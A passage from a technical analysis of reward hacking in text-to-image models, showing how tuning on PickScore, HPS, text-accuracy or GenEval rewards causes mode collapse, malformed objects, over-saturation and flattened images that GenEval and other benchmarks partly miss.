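Position scores barely rose, and even that small gain may have little to do with position, because an image can pass a position prompt only if it contains both objects, and ReNO makes that much more common. Dividing the position score by the two-object score estimates the success rate for images in which both objects appear, though only roughly, since the two tasks use different prompts. For SD-Turbo, this rate is 0.14 before ReNO and 0.15 after it, and for FLUX-schnell it is about 0.23 both before and after. A model that placed two objects next to each other but ignored the requested direction would be correct about a quarter of the time, so optimising the rewards seems to have done little to help either generator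 follow directions.

The same division shows a real gain in attribute binding, with the rate rising from 0.27 to 0.40 for SD-Turbo and from 0.54 to 0.62 for FLUX-schnell. Optimising the four rewards therefore helped the models put the right colour on the right object as well as include both objects.

The difference is similar on T2I-CompBench, where ReNO raised SD-Turbo's score from 0.55 to 0.78 on colour prompts but only from 0.17 to 0.22 on spatial ones. Eyring and colleagues also found that generators of very different sizes ended up with similar scores on both benchmarks. They suggest that the rewards' limited ability to reason about composition limits these scores. For example, if PickScore gives the same score whether a horse is on the left or the right, optimising it cannot teach a model to put the horse on the correct side.

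In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it in up to 77% of comparisons. The prompts came from Parti-Prompts, a set that includes long and artistic descriptions. Images made with ReNO also won more than 60% of comparisons for HyperSDXL, another one-step generator. Eyring and colleagues warn that such crowd studies can be noisy, but these margins are large. Reward scores, GenEval scores and human preference all rose, as one would expect from a real gain.

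### How sensitive the reward is to the prompt

Eyring and colleagues also optimised each reward separately, with the same generator and the same number of steps. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than comparing separate training runs does. The scores below are for SD-Turbo on three attribute-binding categories of T2I-CompBench, with Aesthetic Score in the last column:

| Reward optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic Score |
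|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 5.65 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
| CLIP score | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 5.70 |

ImageReward improved attribute binding far more than the other single rewards, with a gain of 22 points on colour compared with 8 for PickScore. This fits ImageReward's labels, which include explicit ratings of alignment with the prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 raised Aesthetic Score, whereas ImageReward and the CLIP score slightly lowered it.

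However, T2I-CompBench may favour ImageReward. It scores these categories by asking BLIP questions about each image, and ImageReward is built on BLIP, so an image that exploits an error in BLIP could raise both scores. GenEval does not use BLIP, so optimising each reward separately and scoring the resulting images with GenEval would show how much of ImageReward's lead remains.

PickScore has the smallest effect in all three categories, but the effect is still positive. Since mild optimisation of PickScore can improve attribute binding, the checkpoint's 9-point fall on GenEval cannot be due to the reward alone. It must also depend on how strongly or by what method the policy was optimised, or on the model it started from.

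Rewards for rendering text, which score only the words in an image, give a more extreme comparison. When Wang and Pang tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy alone, accuracy reached 0.98 but GenEval fell to 0.15, below the original model's 0.24 without guidance. When they added PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 to the reward, text accuracy reached 0.97 and GenEval was 0.51. The added rewards measure composition imperfectly, but they do penalise the loss of the whole scene.

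### Learning from pairs of images

Methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images, without computing a reward during training, can also damage composition. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied one such method, FlowDPO, using pairs chosen for the accuracy of the text in the image.

FlowDPO compares the model's errors in predicting the direction between noise and each image. Leaving out the comparison with the original model and some scaling, its loss behaves like

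$$\|v_\theta(x^w_t,t)-u^w\|^2 \;-\; \|v_\theta(x^l_t,t)-u^l\|^2,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $w$ marks the preferred image, $l$ the rejected one, and $u$ the correct direction for each. Training lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected image. The second part is risky because a prediction can be wrong in many ways. The model can move away from the rejected image towards a better picture, or towards something that does not look like a natural picture at all. Han and colleagues call the latter manifold drift. More precisely, they mean that the tuned model produces outputs outside the set that the original model could produce.

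They first showed the effect on points in three-dimensional space, where the valid outputs lie on a curved surface and some regions of it are preferred. At its loosest setting, FlowDPO put 92% of points in the preferred regions when viewed from above, but none of them were on the surface. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred examples, put 94% in those regions and kept 88% of all points on the surface.

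They then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text pairs and used GenEval and HPSv3 as held-out scores. With a guidance value of 4.5, the results were:

| | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| FlowDPO with rejection fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 |
| Rejection fine-tuning alone | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
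| Han and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

All five methods used the same pairs, yet their GenEval scores ranged from 17 points below the original model to 7 points above it, so the reward signal alone can't explain the fall. Han and colleagues' method, which adds a term that keeps the model accurate on the preferred images, gained 28 points in text accuracy with no loss on GenEval.

The KL penalty worked much better here than it seems to have in the PickScore run. It kept the GenEval score within a point of the original and allowed high text accuracy. But Han and colleagues still saw noticeably lower quality in the images with the penalty, which neither GenEval nor HPSv3 shows clearly.

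The size of the fall also depends on guidance. FlowDPO scored 0.49 on GenEval at guidance 2.0, which the paper lists as a 22% loss because it compares every result with the original model at guidance 4.5. At guidance 2.0, the original model scores only 0.53, so the loss under equal settings is 4 points, or about 8%. Stronger guidance helps the original model, for which *FlowCPO* (2026), another tuning study, reports 0.59 at guidance 3.0. But raising the FlowDPO model's guidance from 2.0 to 4.5 lowered its GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.46 and its text accuracy from 0.93 to 0.70. Much of the 17-point gap at guidance 4.5 therefore comes from the stronger guidance, which helps the original model and harms the tuned one.

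Han and colleagues distinguish between rewards that measure the whole image, such as PickScore, and those that measure only part of it, such as text accuracy. They argue that drift is easy to notice with a text reward, because the rest of the picture visibly deteriorates, but can occur with PickScore while the pictures still look good. The held-out scores fit this distinction. After FlowDPO training on text, the preference score HPSv3 and GenEval both fell, so either would have revealed the drift. After PickScore tuning, the preference scores rose while GenEval fell. A composition check such as GenEval is therefore most informative when the training reward already favours attractive pictures.

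### Changed noise or changed weights

ReNO's gains might come from not changing the generator's weights. The original generator can make every image ReNO returns, given the right starting noise. Tuning the weights can change the images the model produces from any starting noise, including for prompts that never appeared in training.

Frozen weights do not rule out reward hacking, though. ReNO's term $K$ controls only the length of the noise vector, and a vector of normal length can still contain a pattern that random sampling would almost never produce. Such noise may lead the generator to make images it would otherwise almost never make, and some of these may exploit the rewards. Eyring and colleagues say that this is why they do not try to find the noise with the highest possible reward, and they stop the search after at most 50 steps. The short search could explain ReNO's good results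 just as well as the frozen weights could.

ReNO also differs from the PickScore run in its objective and starting models. It combines four rewards, including ImageReward, which seems to be the most helpful for attribute binding. Without ReNO, four of its five generators score between 0.45 and 0.56 on GenEval, so they have more room to improve than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance, which scores 0.63. The unguided version of that model starts at 0.24 and gained GenEval points in every PickScore run in the table above. Low starting scores cannot fully explain ReNO's gains, because FLUX-schnell started at 0.64 and still gained 8 points.

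Some direct evidence suggests that stronger optimisation lowers GenEval scores. The reproduced and published runs of Zheng and colleagues' method used the same reward and starting model, and the longer run scored 10 points lower on GenEval. But Wang and Pang's result shows that a high PickScore does not always come with that loss, and Han and colleagues' results show how much the training method can matter even on identical data.

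A controlled experiment could separate these explanations by optimising PickScore on SD-Turbo in two ways, searching over the noise and tuning the weights, and comparing GenEval scores at several matched levels of PickScore. If the tuned weights score lower at every level, changing the weights is part of the problem. If the two methods score the same and both fall at high PickScore, the strength of optimisation matters more. Repeating the experiment with ImageReward would show whether a more prompt-sensitive reward delays or prevents the fall.

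## Forms of reward hacking that GenEval misses

A model can exploit its reward and still do well on GenEval, because GenEval checks only whether each picture matches a short, templated prompt, and the prompts cover only 80 kinds of object. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides prompt following into 27 abilities for its own benchmark and counts four that GenEval covers. A tuned model can also get worse in ways unrelated to prompt following, such as losing variety, drawing malformed objects or giving every picture the same garish colours, while its GenEval score holds steady.

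### Loss of variety

The policy that Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore without a KL penalty drew nearly the same image from every seed, whereas a run with the penalty kept its variety. The average scores hardly distinguish the two runs:

| | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, test prompts | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.16 | 4.22 |
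| ImageReward | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.57 | 3.66 |

Liu and colleagues judged variety by looking at the images, and they report neither a diversity score nor a GenEval score for the run without the penalty. But GenEval could not have registered the collapse directly. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the chance that the model draws image $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $z(x,c)$ be 1 if the image passes and 0 if it fails. The expected score for the prompt is

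$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \sum_x p(x\mid c)\,z(x,c).$$

GenEval's score for a prompt depends on how often the model's images pass, not on how varied they are, so a collapse in diversity can raise it. If the original model passes a prompt 60% of the time and the tuned model always produces the same passing image, the score for that prompt rises from 0.6 to 1.

Collapse may show up indirectly in the saved verdicts, as greater agreement among the four images for each prompt. If each image passes independently with probability 0.6, about 84% of prompts will have both passes and failures. If every seed gives the same picture, the four verdicts always agree. They also tend to agree when some prompts are easy and others hard, so a rise in agreement is only a reason to look at the pictures.

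Preference tuning reduces variety because the reward scores one image at a time. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) groups a prompt's possible images into clusters and shows that the average reward is highest when the model draws only from the best-scoring cluster. A KL penalty changes this optimum. For the objective given earlier, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x\mid c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

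Suppose the original model uses two styles equally often. If one style's reward is higher by $\beta$, the best policy uses that style 73% of the time, and if it is higher by $5\beta$, more than 99% of the time. Without a penalty, the best policy always uses the style with the higher reward, however small the difference.

The random starting noise does not prevent this. Zhang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that Liu and colleagues' method fixes the amount of noise, but the network learns how to turn noise into images. Training can therefore lead many seeds to the same picture. Zhang and Liu examined a checkpoint trained on GenEval's own reward without a KL penalty. Its seeds gave near-identical compositions on the same pale background, yet 92% of its images passed a strict version of the GenEval test, compared with 91% for a checkpoint trained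 with the penalty. The high score is unsurprising because GenEval was the reward, but it confirms that a collapsed model can pass.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured loss of variety after preference tuning. They built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that request particular kinds of faces, art styles, layouts and photographic tones. They then used Liu and colleagues' method to tune FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2.1, either alone or combined with CLIP similarity:

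| | Original model | Tuned on HPSv2.1 | Tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Variety of photographic tones | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 |

Tuning on HPSv2.1 alone lowered GenEval by 15 points, which was a clear warning. Tuning on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity lowered GenEval by less than 3 points, which could be chance, but coverage of styles fell by about a quarter and variety of tones by nearly as much. A developer who relied on GenEval would probably have accepted the second model. CLIP similarity rewards a match with the prompt, which may explain why it preserved composition better than variety.

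DivGenBench measures whether a model can still produce different things on request. A model could draw every requested style and still give only one picture per prompt, so loss of variety across seeds needs a separate measurement. The usual measure is the average distance between images that different seeds produce for the same prompt:

$$D(c) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) computes $d$ with LPIPS and DreamSim, two measures that compare images using neural-network features. Zhang and Liu use features from the DINOv2 network and eight seeds per prompt. GenEval uses four images per prompt, which gives six pairs to average. The baseline is the original model, run with the same seeds and guidance.

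Failed images differ a lot from one another, so this measure counts mistakes as variety. Zhang and Liu found that $D$ fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training on GenEval with a KL penalty, but part of the fall came from the model making fewer errors. Comparing only images that pass GenEval reduces this problem. The result also depends on which differences the features capture. For example, the similarity measure in *DivRL* (2026), a method for making varied pictures of a given subject, responds more to changes in structure than to changes in meaning. Such a measure could miss a narrowing of subject matter if shapes and viewpoints still vary.

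### Malformed objects

Object detectors have to identify things that are partly hidden, blurred or seen from unusual angles, so they tolerate odd shapes. The full results for the 202 pairs of clean and malformed images that Hong and colleagues assembled show how a detector compares with other scorers. A tie counts as half correct:

| | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
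|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM (prompt matching) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

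Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.035 for a scorer that never ties. HPS and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, which developers use to check image quality, scored the malformed image higher more often than chance would explain, so they may favour this kind of damage.

The detector instead failed by giving both images the same score, which it did in 143 pairs. In the other 59, it scored the clean image higher 46 times (78%), nearly as often as ArtifactReward. One tied pair was for "a photo of a bird above a scissors", a prompt much like GenEval's. The detector gave both images a perfect 1.0, while HPS gave the malformed image the higher score. A policy tuned on HPS could therefore gain reward by drawing such images, and a detector would not penalise it.

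These counts come from Grounding DINO, whereas GenEval uses Mask2Former, so they do not directly measure GenEval's error. Running Mask2Former on the same pairs would measure it. GenEval could produce even more ties, because it scores each image only as pass or fail, so any two images that both pass get the same score.

ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues developed, is a vision-language model that judges whether an image contains unrealistic faults. They started with a simple question about artefacts and about 200 example images. A program repeatedly collected the model's mistakes, used a language model to suggest why they occurred, and rewrote the question. The vision-language model's own weights stayed the same. Its score is the probability of answering "no" to the final question, as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

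$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}}+p_{\mathrm{no}}}.$$

Running this judge on images from the original and the tuned model would catch much of what the detector misses. But the judge preferred the malformed image in 39 of the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues do not say whether those pairs were separate from the images used to refine the question, so 0.80 may be too high. The final question also mentions irregular object placement, and GenEval prompts describe strange scenes, such as a horse beside a broccoli, so the judge may mistake a correct image for a faulty one.

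Hong and colleagues used ArtifactReward mainly as an extra training reward. They tested the results on EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model to rate how faithfully images depict things. Tuning the smaller Janus-Pro model on HPS alone lowered its score from 0.764 to 0.757, while tuning it on both HPS and ArtifactReward raised the score to 0.930. A developer who trains this way needs a different judge to check for artefacts, because the policy may learn to exploit ArtifactReward's errors too.

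### Colour, lighting and style

GenEval's colour tasks use only broad colour names, so a red umbrella still passes if the red becomes unnaturally vivid. No prompt specifies the lighting, so GenEval doesn't test that either.

Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2 and saw the HPSv2 score keep rising as the images deteriorated. At about step 160, image quality collapsed and the colours became severely over-saturated. A separate run on UnifiedReward drifted towards unnaturally dark images, again with a rising reward. Wang and colleagues also scored the tuned models on other measures, including UniGenBench, their benchmark of 27 abilities:

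| | Original model | Tuned on HPSv2 | Tuned on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.629 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| UniGenBench overall | 61.3 | 58.8 | 63.6 |
| UniGenBench style | 83.9 | 75.2 | 86.1 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |

GenEval fell by nearly 4 points in the HPSv2 run, which indicates some damage, but this drop does not measure saturation. The UnifiedReward run shows more clearly what GenEval can miss. Its images became too dark, yet every score in the table improved, including GenEval and the score for drawing a requested style. A broader test of prompt following would therefore not have caught the darkening either.

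Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to GRPO's division of rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. When all the scores are close, this division magnifies tiny differences into what they call an illusory advantage. For fixed reward differences, the size of the update is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$.

A made-up example shows how this could favour saturated colours. Suppose that quality differences within a group contribute a standard deviation of 0.020 to the rewards, and an independent bias towards saturation contributes 0.002. The correlation between an image's advantage and its saturation bonus is 0.10. Later in training, the contribution from quality differences has shrunk to 0.001 while the bias is unchanged, so the correlation rises to 0.89. Normalisation keeps the updates as large as before, but they now mostly reward saturation.

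Some evidence fits this explanation. HPSv2 gives more tightly clustered scores within a group than UnifiedReward does, and the HPSv2 run deteriorated sooner, but the two rewards also differ in other ways. In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it outscored. This greatly reduced the dark drift, and the GenEval score rose slightly further, to 0.681.

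They conclude that maximising absolute scores causes much of the problem. However, small score differences can still have large effects when win rates are used. If eight images all have different scores, their win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, whether the scores are far apart or almost equal. Switching to win rates does limit the influence of a single image with an unusually high score, which may be why it helped. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using win rates than for the explanation based on illusory advantages.

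Normalisation also cannot produce the wrong look by itself, because the reward must already give that look higher scores. Chen and colleagues found such a bias in HPSv2.1, which tends to score smooth, glossy images highly. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image, the image's score fell.

A developer can detect a change of style by comparing each tuned image with the original model's image for the same prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with an automatic judge, because a single image may not reveal that a model has shifted towards photorealism. Averaging pixel values over the 2,212 GenEval images would be an easy first check for saturation and darkness. The same paper reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text. GenEval does not penalise such text if the required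 objects are still recognisable, but a judge can detect it without a reference image.

These comparisons measure change, which may not be harmful, since people might prefer somewhat brighter or more photographic images. Each automatic check also targets a known fault, so a policy that exploits the reward in a new way could pass them all.

### Equal scores, different images

People can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports two tuned models with almost the same PickScore, but people clearly preferred one model's images.

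Mao and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 3, which had a PickScore of 21.70. Liu and colleagues' method raised the score to 22.82. Mao and colleagues' own method, Adv-GRPO, raised it to 22.78 but updated the reward during training. Adv-GRPO compared the policy's images with reference images from another model, Qwen-Image. When the policy's images scored higher on average, Mao and colleagues treated this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to distinguish the references from the policy's images. This lowered the reward for whatever the policy had been exploiting.

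Twelve expert evaluators compared pairs of images from the two tuned models and chose the better one on aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality. Quality covered fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from distortion. The paper reports that Adv-GRPO won 70% of the comparisons on quality, but its introduction gives that figure for aesthetics. It is unclear which is correct, though Mao and colleagues report that Adv-GRPO did better on both.

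The paper also describes the study's size in two different ways. The main text reports 100 prompts for each reward setting and 12,000 judgements across ten comparisons, which implies 12 judgements per image pair. The appendix reports three experts per question and 300 judgements in total. Even with only 100 independent questions, a 70% win rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

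The evaluators also judged the images from Liu and colleagues' method to be lower in quality than the original model's, although PickScore had risen by more than a point. This is direct human evidence of damage that the reward did not measure. But human evaluations can also miss damage, depending on what evaluators are asked. Adv-GRPO's images won 72.6% of comparisons with the original model on aesthetics, so a study of aesthetics alone would have shown a clear success, even though Mao and colleagues acknowledge that PickScore training still reduced image quality somewhat.

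Mao and colleagues report no GenEval scores for this pair of models, so the study does not show whether the scores would have differed. They might not have, because GenEval doesn't measure aesthetics or distortion. If two models have equal PickScores and equal GenEval scores, a developer therefore still needs a human comparison before treating them as equally good.

Human comparison is slow and expensive, so developers can usually use it on only a few checkpoints. Raters may also favour a model if they know which one made each image, and Mao and colleagues do not say whether their evaluators knew. Their experts agreed on scoring criteria beforehand, which makes the answers more consistent but may make them less representative of ordinary users.

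Comparing one image from each model also cannot reveal a loss of variety. A policy that generates the same attractive image for every seed can win all of these comparisons. Showing raters images from four seeds per model side by side would make the repetition visible.

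## When GenEval becomes the training target

Some developers tune image models on GenEval itself because it gives a clear signal for skills that models learn poorly from preference rewards, such as placing one object to the left of another. The score is then no longer an independent check, because training can raise it either by making images match their prompts better or by exploiting mistakes in the detector or colour classifier. Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with human judgments only on images from sources that nobody had tuned to satisfy the detector.

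### A reward built from GenEval's scorer

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way. They made the training prompts with GenEval's own script and removed the test prompts. They included more prompts from tasks that the original model often failed.

GenEval's verdict is pass or fail, but their reward gives partial credit. For a counting prompt it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

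where $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four clocks, an image with three earns 0.75 and an image with eight earns 0. For position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward if it has the right number of objects, and the rest if the position or colour is also right.

Partial credit helps because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of images. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24. If a model gets a prompt right 1% of the time, about 79% of these groups contain no correct image. A pass-or-fail reward would give all 24 images in those groups the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, an image with three clocks scores higher than an image with two.

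GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95:

| | Share of training prompts | Original model | Tuned on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two object | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The tuned model scored 0.95 on GenEval with only 2.5 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 0.84. But the tuned model was trained on GenEval's templates with GenEval's scorer, so its higher score does not make it the better model for prompts in general.

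Removing the test prompts from the training set gives the test only limited protection, because some templates allow few combinations. With 80 object names and three numbers, only 240 counting prompts are possible, and the test uses 80 of them. A training set without "two clocks" can still include "three clocks" and "four clocks". For single objects, the test uses every possible prompt. Training can therefore fit a model to the test's wording, objects and scorer without using any of the exact test prompts.

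### The same GenEval score with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues ran the training twice, with and without a KL penalty, and scored both models on the general prompts of DrawBench:

| | Original model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
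| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

The two tuned models have similar GenEval scores but differ on every other score. GenEval is the training reward here and the preference scores are the held-out check, which reverses their usual roles. The preference scores did not reflect the loss of variety after PickScore tuning, but they share little with GenEval's detector and work well in this case.

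The damage without the penalty was large. PickScore fell by 1.18. Under the formula used to train PickScore, a person choosing between two images with that gap would pick the higher-scoring one about 76% of the time. DeQA, which responds to distortion and damaged texture, fell by 1.30, compared with 0.41 after the text-rendering run without a penalty.

With the penalty, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores rose above the original model's. Both partly measure how well an image matches its prompt, so better composition may explain the rise. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, four times the value in their PickScore run. A detector reward doesn't measure lighting, texture or background, so it may need a stronger penalty to keep them from degrading.

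Guidance complicates the comparison here too. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on GenEval alone, without guidance, and reached 0.98 in about 1,000 updates:

| | Original, no guidance | Original, with guidance | Tuned on GenEval, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Text-rendering accuracy | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 21.92 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 | 0.251 |
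| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The tuned model scored higher than the unguided original on every measure. Compared with the guided original, it gained 35 points on GenEval but lost 23 points on text accuracy and did worse on all three preference scores. A user who already had the guided model would therefore get better composition but worse results on some other measures.

### High scores and flat pictures

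Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, examined what high-scoring images look like. They tuned FLUX.1 Dev on GenEval with Liu and colleagues' method and with their own, GDRO, which learns from images generated in advance. They then used UnifiedReward to rate the images from 1 to 5 for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style:

| | GenEval | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
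| Original model | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, step 680 | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, step 920 | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 |
| GDRO, step 700 | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 |

The images from Liu and colleagues' method were almost flat drawings at a GenEval score of 0.89. The effect was already strong at 0.85. The supplement to *GDRO* describes plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to one another at that score, with examples including "a photo of a tv below a cow" and "a photo of a refrigerator above a baseball bat".

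The scoring rules may explain why this style scores well. Large, separate objects on a plain background more easily pass the strict confidence threshold for counting, and the position rule does not require a refrigerator to be bigger than a bat. Background detail does not raise the score and may cause a false detection.

The damage was obvious in the pictures, but average coherence fell by only 0.11 and average style by 0.15. The alignment score was misleading because it rose as the images got flatter. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts describe only objects and their attributes. A flat drawing of a wine glass and a bear contains everything that "a photo of a wine glass and a bear" lists, so losing detail barely reduces alignment.

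Their text-rendering experiment supports this explanation, because its prompts describe whole scenes. The alignment score rose from 3.257 to 3.288 when text accuracy reached 0.87, then fell to 3.116 at 0.95, as huge lettering crowded out the rest of the scene. The scorer, starting model and tuning method were the same as in the GenEval experiment, but the prompts included details that the tuned model no longer drew.

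Wang and colleagues also asked 21 people to compare images from the text-rendering experiment. The original model won 33% of the comparisons on quality, and the most heavily tuned model won 8%. They did not run this study on the GenEval images, so the evidence of damage there comes from UnifiedReward and the pictures they show. They list no KL coefficient among the settings for Liu and colleagues' method. The flattening may partly reflect a weak KL penalty, since Liu and colleagues used a suitable penalty to avoid most of the quality loss on another model.

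### CLIPScore as a check on GenEval training

In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) report a check with the same weakness. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 0.97, then measured CLIPScore and PickScore on GenEval's test prompts. CLIPScore rose from 0.289 to 0.316, while PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. The researchers took the rise in CLIPScore as a sign that the GenEval gain did not come from reward hacking.

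But a flat drawing of the right objects could also raise CLIPScore on such short prompts. CLIPScore is also not fully independent of the reward, because GenEval uses a CLIP model to classify colours. The result makes it unlikely that the model produces nonsense that fools only the detector, but it cannot rule out the simplification that Wang and colleagues saw.

The fall in PickScore is more informative. Lee and colleagues report that PickScore improved early in training and declined later. They attribute the decline to GenEval favouring simple, unambiguous images that its detector recognises easily. The loss of 0.39 is moderate. PickScore's formula implies that a person comparing two images with that gap would choose the original model's image about 60% of the time. Scoring the model on DrawBench too would show whether it simplifies images even when the prompt asks for a detailed scene.

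### A corrected score and its arbitrary constants

Wang and colleagues tried to combine GenEval and image quality in one number. If $r$ is the GenEval score and $\hat u$ is the average of UnifiedReward's coherence and style scores, their corrected score is

$$r_{\mathrm{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2.$$

The original model has $r=0.618$ and $\hat u=3.428$, which gives a corrected score of 0.465. With Liu and colleagues' method, the corrected score started to fall after about 100 GPU-hours, although GenEval kept rising. The corrected score was 0.476 at step 680 and 0.464 at step 920, slightly below the original model's. GDRO reached 0.515.

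They subtract 3 because $\hat u$ is usually between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 to make the charts easier to draw. Adding 0.2 changes no ranking, but subtracting 3 does. These are the values of $r(\hat u-k)$ for three choices of $k$, calculated from their published scores:

| | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=3.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.50 | 0.265 | 0.141 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, step 680 | 1.98 | 0.275 | 0.105 |
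| Liu and colleagues' method, step 920 | 2.05 | 0.264 | 0.086 |
| GDRO, step 700 | 2.02 | 0.315 | 0.145 |

At $k=1$, the bottom of UnifiedReward's scale, the model with the flattest images ranks first, but at $k=3.2$, both models produced by Liu and colleagues' method rank far below the original. The value of $k$ sets how much quality a developer should give up for a gain in GenEval, which cannot be determined from the data.

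Wang and colleagues include the alignment score for text rendering but drop it for GenEval because it rises with hacking there. With it, the corrected score would have been 0.507 at step 680 and 0.509 at step 920, with no decline between those steps. Their reason for dropping it is sound, but it depends on having already recognised the hacking in the images. They acknowledge that the corrected score follows the trend of hacking but doesn't measure its degree precisely.

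GDRO and the method from Liu and colleagues both reached a GenEval score of 0.852, but GDRO had higher coherence and style. Because the GenEval scores match, this comparison holds for any constant and doesn't require deciding how to weigh GenEval against quality.

### How much of the gain is real

Flat pictures can still have better composition, and the position task gives the clearest evidence that Liu and colleagues' model improved at composition. The ratio of its position score to its two-object score rose from 0.31 to about 1.00, while the same ratio hardly changed in Eyring and colleagues' noise search. Cleaner images make objects easier to detect, but they do not put the objects in the correct positions.

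Liu and colleagues also trained a model on prompts that used 60 of the object classes and tested it on the other 20:

| | Original model | Tuned on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two object | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 |

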